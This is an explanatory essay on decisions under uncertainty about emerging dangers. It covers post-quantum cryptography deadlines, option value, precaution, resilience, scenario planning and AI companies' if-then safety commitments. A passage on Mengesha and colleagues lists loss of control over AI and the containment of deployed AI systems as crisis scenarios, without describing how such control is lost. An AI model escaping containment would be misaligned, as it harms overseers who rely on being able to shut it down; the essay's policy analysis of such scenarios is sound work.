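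The rule is less strict for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a document or a piece of software. Somebody who gets a quantum computer in 2041 cannot use it to install a forged update on a computer in 2035. For most signatures x is therefore close to zero, and the organisation in the example has seven years to spare. Devices that cannot change how they check signatures are an exception. For example, if such a satellite will fly for twenty years, its makers need to build in the new method before launch.

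### When could the machine arrive?

When a quantum computer will be able to break RSA encryption depends on how fast engineers build larger machines and how large a machine is needed. Estimates of the required size have fallen sharply. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that 20 million noisy qubits could break a standard RSA key in eight hours. (Noisy qubits make errors, so a machine has to combine many of them into each reliable one.) Under the same hardware assumptions, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) estimated that fewer than a million noisy qubits could do it in less than a week.

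The smaller machine is also much slower. Twenty million qubits running for eight hours use 160 million qubit-hours, and a million running for a week use 168 million. But large machines are hard to build, so a small, slow one will probably come first.

Gidney adds that researchers had widely assumed that breaking a key of n bits would take at least n reliable qubits. Nobody had proved this, and in 2024 three other researchers found a method that uses only slightly more than half as many. A forecaster who extrapolated only the trend in the size of quantum computers would have missed this change.

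In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely it is that a quantum computer capable of breaking codes will exist by various dates. On average, the experts gave it a 28–49% chance within ten years and a 51–70% chance within fifteen. They chose from broad bands of probability, so the low figure in each range averages the bottoms of the chosen bands and the high figure averages the tops. In the previous edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*, the ten-year figure was 19–34%.

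The consultant Marin Ivezic (2026), in a commentary also called *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, doubts that such a small survey can measure a change of this size. One band runs from 30% to 70%, so the average can jump if two or three people move to the next band. None of the experts works in China. He points out that several papers appeared too late for the experts to consider, including one that put the required size below 100,000 qubits on optimistic assumptions. These papers suggest that even the higher figures may be too low. Both he and Mosca run companies that sell advice about this danger, so neither has much reason to play it down.

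### The earliest plausible date

An organisation that applies the rule has to choose one value of z, and it would be a mistake to make the obvious choice, the date by which the machine is as likely as not to exist. On the survey's figures, that date is between ten and fifteen years away, say twelve. Suppose an organisation needs four years of secrecy and six years to change its systems. With z at twelve, the rule allows it to wait two years. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it will be too late, because the machine could arrive in under twelve years.

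The rule therefore needs an early but plausible date, and how early depends on the costs of starting early and of being late. Suppose starting now costs £5 million more than starting in two years, and being late would cost £100 million. Starting now is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of being late by more than five percentage points. The same comparison limits how cautious to be. If the chance that some government will secretly finish a machine next year is one in a thousand, preventing the £100 million loss it would cause is worth only £100,000.

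In 2015, Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that a machine able to break a standard RSA key would exist by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. As of 2026, no such machine is known to exist. He had given this outcome a six in seven chance, so it is only weak evidence that his estimates were too high.

### Official dates

Governments have brought their deadlines forward. In 2022 the United States had a general goal of 2035. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an order President Trump signed in June, sets earlier dates for the most sensitive civilian systems. The other dates in the table come from ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*, GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* and Coker's *NIST Publishes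 Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (2026).

| Who | What they should have done | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies | Changed how their most sensitive systems agree on secret keys | End of 2030 |
| US agencies | Changed digital signatures in the same systems | End of 2031 |
| US agencies | Changed everything else | 2035 |
| US national security bodies | Stopped buying commercial systems that lack the new methods | 2027 |
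| EU critical infrastructure | Completed the change | 2030 |
| Australia | Completed the change | 2030 |
| Canada | Changed urgent systems, then the rest | 2031 and 2035 |
| Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft | Completed the change | 2029 |

In October, NIST published its final plan for the change, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). Past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from a finished standard to full use, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Counting from August 2024, that would mean finishing between 2034 and 2044, but the agencies have only a little over six years for their most sensitive systems. MeriTalk also reports that a 2025 audit of 24 agencies found that none had fully listed its vulnerable encryption, estimated the cost and tested replacements. The audit came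 before the new order, so the agencies may have made progress since.

Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, calls the 2031 deadline "too late. Way too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. Whether she is right depends on how long the data must stay secret. A plan that must stay secret until 2045 is already at risk whenever someone sends it with the old encryption, but 2031 may be early enough for data that loses its value within a year.

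Moving early is also risky, because a new encryption method may turn out to be weak. Techzine reports that in 2022 two Belgian researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, one of the candidates to replace RSA, in 62 minutes. Organisations can guard against this by combining an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. NIST accepts such combinations but regards them as temporary, since they cost more and are more complicated to run.

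### What waiting is worth

Anyone who waited until after 2022 to choose a replacement would have known to avoid SIKE. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how to value this kind of learning when a decision cannot be undone. Their paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, is about building on wild land that nobody could restore. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year.

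Suppose a company can release a new product that would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. The product has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case it does harm of 100 in the second period.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | 10 | 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10 | 0 |
| Wait, and learn the truth meanwhile | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
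| Release now, and withdraw in time if dangerous | 10 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 18 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 8 if the company learns in the meantime whether the product is safe, because it then releases only a safe product. If the danger can be discovered only by using the product, the company knows no more in the second period than in the first. Releasing the product then would be worth −10, so the company never releases it, and waiting is worth 0.

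Arrow and Fisher's main point is that an analyst who ignores the chance to learn can approve an irreversible release too early. If p is the chance that the product is dangerous, releasing it now is worth 20 − 100p, so she approves it whenever p is below 20%. But waiting and learning is worth 10(1 − p), so immediate release is better only if p is below about 11%. If the chance is 15%, she will approve a product that the company should have held back. This result does not depend on risk aversion. It also does not always favour waiting, since at a 5% chance of danger an immediate release is worth 15 and waiting is worth 9.5.

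The value of a delay depends on the research people do during it. In the original example, waiting is worth 2 instead of 8 if studies have a one-in-four chance of settling the question. The official 1925 study of leaded petrol was too short to detect a slow poison, but researchers can use a pause on mirror bacteria to test immune responses to mirror molecules.

The best result in the table comes from a release that the company can withdraw in time. The danger must become apparent before most of the harm occurs, and the company must still control the product. An AI developer keeps that control if it offers a model as an online service, but loses it if it publishes the weights.

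### Precaution

Officials seldom have figures like these for a technology that nobody has built. People who have thought about how to decide without them mostly favour precaution, resilience, planning across many scenarios, or if-then commitments.

Supporters of precaution hold that a threat of serious or irreversible harm justifies acting before the evidence is complete. Governments adopted a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which covers environmental damage and calls only for cost-effective measures. Stronger versions require developers to show that a product is safe before anyone uses it. One argument for this requirement is that the people who sell a technology usually control most of the research on it. The makers of leaded petrol did so for about forty years, and finding harm would have threatened their sales.

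The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle rules out every course of action, including the precaution itself. A country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people every year. Delaying a medicine until its makers have proved it safe also risks the lives of the patients it would have saved.

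Defenders can limit the principle to cases where the worst outcome on one side is irreversible and far worse than anything on the other. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. Mirror bacteria fit it well, because people would lose little by never making them. Advanced AI fits less well, because it might help cure diseases as well as cause disasters, and people disagree about how likely either is.

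### Resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky also started from our ignorance about the future but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, preventing dangers before they do damage, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and learn from them. He argued that most imagined dangers never materialise, so a society that tries to prevent them all will waste most of its effort. Wealth, knowledge and spare capacity help against dangers nobody imagined.

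Suppose a country's analysts can list 100 hazards and know that exactly one will occur, causing £1 billion of damage. Preventing each hazard costs £10 million, so preventing them all costs as much as the disaster. For £200 million, the country could instead build up hospitals, stockpiles and emergency services that would halve the damage from any of the hazards, bringing the total cost, including the remaining damage, to £700 million. But if the analysts could narrow the list to ten hazards, preventing all ten would be much cheaper, at £100 million. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation works well when people know what is coming, and his disagreement with supporters of precaution is largely about how often people have that knowledge.

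Narayanan and Kapoor apply this approach to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They would rather strengthen the defences an attacker has to get past than restrict who may have powerful AI. Such defences, which include fixing software flaws and screening orders for dangerous DNA, also work against attackers who do not use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few organisations, where a single failure could do great damage.

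Resilience can give an organisation more time, but it is little help when nobody can recover from the harm. In the earlier example, designing systems so that engineers can replace an encryption method in two years instead of eight reduces Mosca's sum from 18 years to 12, which leaves the organisation three years to spare. But nothing the organisation does later can protect a message that a spy has already copied. Recovery would be just as difficult after mirror bacteria had spread through the soil.

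Those who favour resilience can answer that very few hazards do all their damage at once, and that when prevention fails, as it sometimes does, a country that relied on it has no second defence. This is a good answer for AI-assisted cyberattacks, which have to succeed against one target after another, but a much weaker one for an organism that spreads by itself.

### Planning across many scenarios

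Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Robert Lempert and two colleagues at RAND developed a method for such cases in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners test each option against many possible futures, look for those in which it fails badly, and prefer an option that does tolerably well in nearly all the futures tested. Many also decide in advance which measurements, called signposts, would lead them to change the plan.

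A hypothetical town needs a sea wall but does not know whether the sea will rise by 0.3, 0.8 or 1.5 metres. A low wall costs £100 million and protects against a rise of up to half a metre. A flood would do £600 million of damage. A high wall costs £400 million and is enough in all three cases. The town could also build a low wall on wide foundations for £150 million, then spend another £300 million raising it if the sea rises by 0.4 metres.

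| Option | Cost if sea rises 0.3 m | 0.8 m | 1.5 m | Largest excess over the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | £100m | £700m | £700m | £300m |
| High wall | £400m | £400m | £400m | £300m |
| Low wall that the town can raise | £150m | £450m | £450m | £50m |

The wall with wide foundations is never the cheapest option, but it costs at most £50 million more than the cheapest. The town can choose it without agreeing on how likely each sea-level rise is, though the plan works only if builders can raise the wall in less time than the sea takes to rise from 0.4 to 0.5 metres.

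Mengesha and colleagues use this approach to ask what governments need to be able to do in an AI crisis. They sort crises into four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Within each group they choose scenarios that differ as much as possible, for instance in whether anyone intended the outcome. They also list 65 actions a government might take, such as shutting down a model or coordinating with allies. For each combination of scenario and action, a rater judges whether the action would help, whether officials could improvise it, whether anything else could replace it, and what side effects it would have.

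The full table pairs each of 28 scenarios with each of 65 capabilities, for 1,820 combinations. The pilot covered only 13 of the capabilities, the researchers did the rating themselves, and no judgement had more than two raters. Officials could have improvised only one of the 13 reasonably well. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, the response would fail if any one of 12 capabilities was missing. Getting government bodies to act and working with other countries ranked near the top under most of the methods the researchers tried for setting priorities.

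They suggest that, if this pattern holds, governments could start on these two before agreeing on how much risk to accept. That is sensible, but the pattern supports it less than it appears to, because all the rankings use the same few ratings and coordination would help in almost any emergency. When the researchers counted only actions that would stop a crisis, mobilising government bodies qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use came first with 32%.

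Critics can object that choosing scenarios involves implicit judgments about probability. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners once used were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities towards it. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that giving every scenario equal weight is itself a choice. They answer that planners should revise the set regularly and state how they chose it, so that others can challenge the choice. Their method also covers what a government should have ready but sets no triggers for when to act.

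### If-then commitments

A trigger is the main part of an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated protective measure if a stated capability or warning sign appears. Holden Karnofsky argued for using such commitments with AI in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does. Someone who thinks the capability is fifty years away gives up very little by making the promise.

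The weakness of this approach is that a warning may leave too little time to respond. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build and the relevant ability doubles every 131 days, the middle of METR's three estimates of the doubling time for the length of software tasks. The ability then grows almost sevenfold in that year, so the trigger needs to be at about a seventh of the dangerous level. Setting it that low will cause more false alarms. Mengesha and colleagues add that developers' thresholds differ substantially, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

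The other doubt is whether anyone will keep an expensive promise. Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2023 and pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In May 2025 it released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, without proof that they were needed, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. This part of the policy worked much as intended.

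In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under version 3.0 of the policy, the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic had never had to pause under the old pledge.

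The two-period example illustrates Anthropic's reasoning. Suppose a competitor will release the same irreversible product now whatever the company does, and a second release adds no further danger. The expected harm is then 20 in either case. If the company also releases now, the total is 10 + 10 − 20 = 0. If it waits until the second period, the total is 10 − 20 = −10, and the delay prevents no harm. The result changes if a pause would persuade the competitor to wait, or if each additional release adds to the danger. Even if Anthropic was right, its decision shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise just when keeping it would start to hurt the company.

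OpenAI's promise faced a more direct test. Its Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

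On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers may use its full cyber abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

This is some evidence in favour of if-then commitments. OpenAI announced that its own product had crossed a danger line, and it had restrictions in place before the public could use the product. However, OpenAI also drew the line, assessed the model and judged the restrictions sufficient. The restrictions let it keep selling Astra, whereas the pause that Anthropic dropped would have stopped its work. Two companies are too few to establish a rule, but so far the promises that have survived are those a company could keep while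 still releasing its models.

The first Critical model came only about seven months after the first High one, which gives governments little time to organise their own defences. Mengesha and colleagues point out that when a model crosses a developer's threshold, this triggers measures only by that developer. Laws such as California's now require companies to report serious incidents, but a report is of little use unless an agency has the staff and legal powers to act on it.

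### Forecasts under the EU code

A developer that makes an if-then commitment still needs to forecast when it will reach the threshold, because safeguards take time to build. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires such forecasts from companies that sign its chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models. Each company must define levels of risk, describe the safeguards for each level, and estimate when it will have a model above the highest level its existing models have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

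Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Companies that sign submit their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. They only have to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary for dealing with the risks, so outsiders may never see the forecasts.

A distribution is much more useful than a single date, for the same reason that Mosca's rule needs an early date. Suppose a developer thinks it will most likely reach the next level in 18 months, and its safeguards take a year to build. The most likely date leaves six months to spare. But if the developer also sees a 20% chance of reaching that level within a year, there is a 20% chance that its safeguards will be late even if it starts today. The AI Office could compare these forecasts with what happens to learn how well developers foresee the abilities of their own models.
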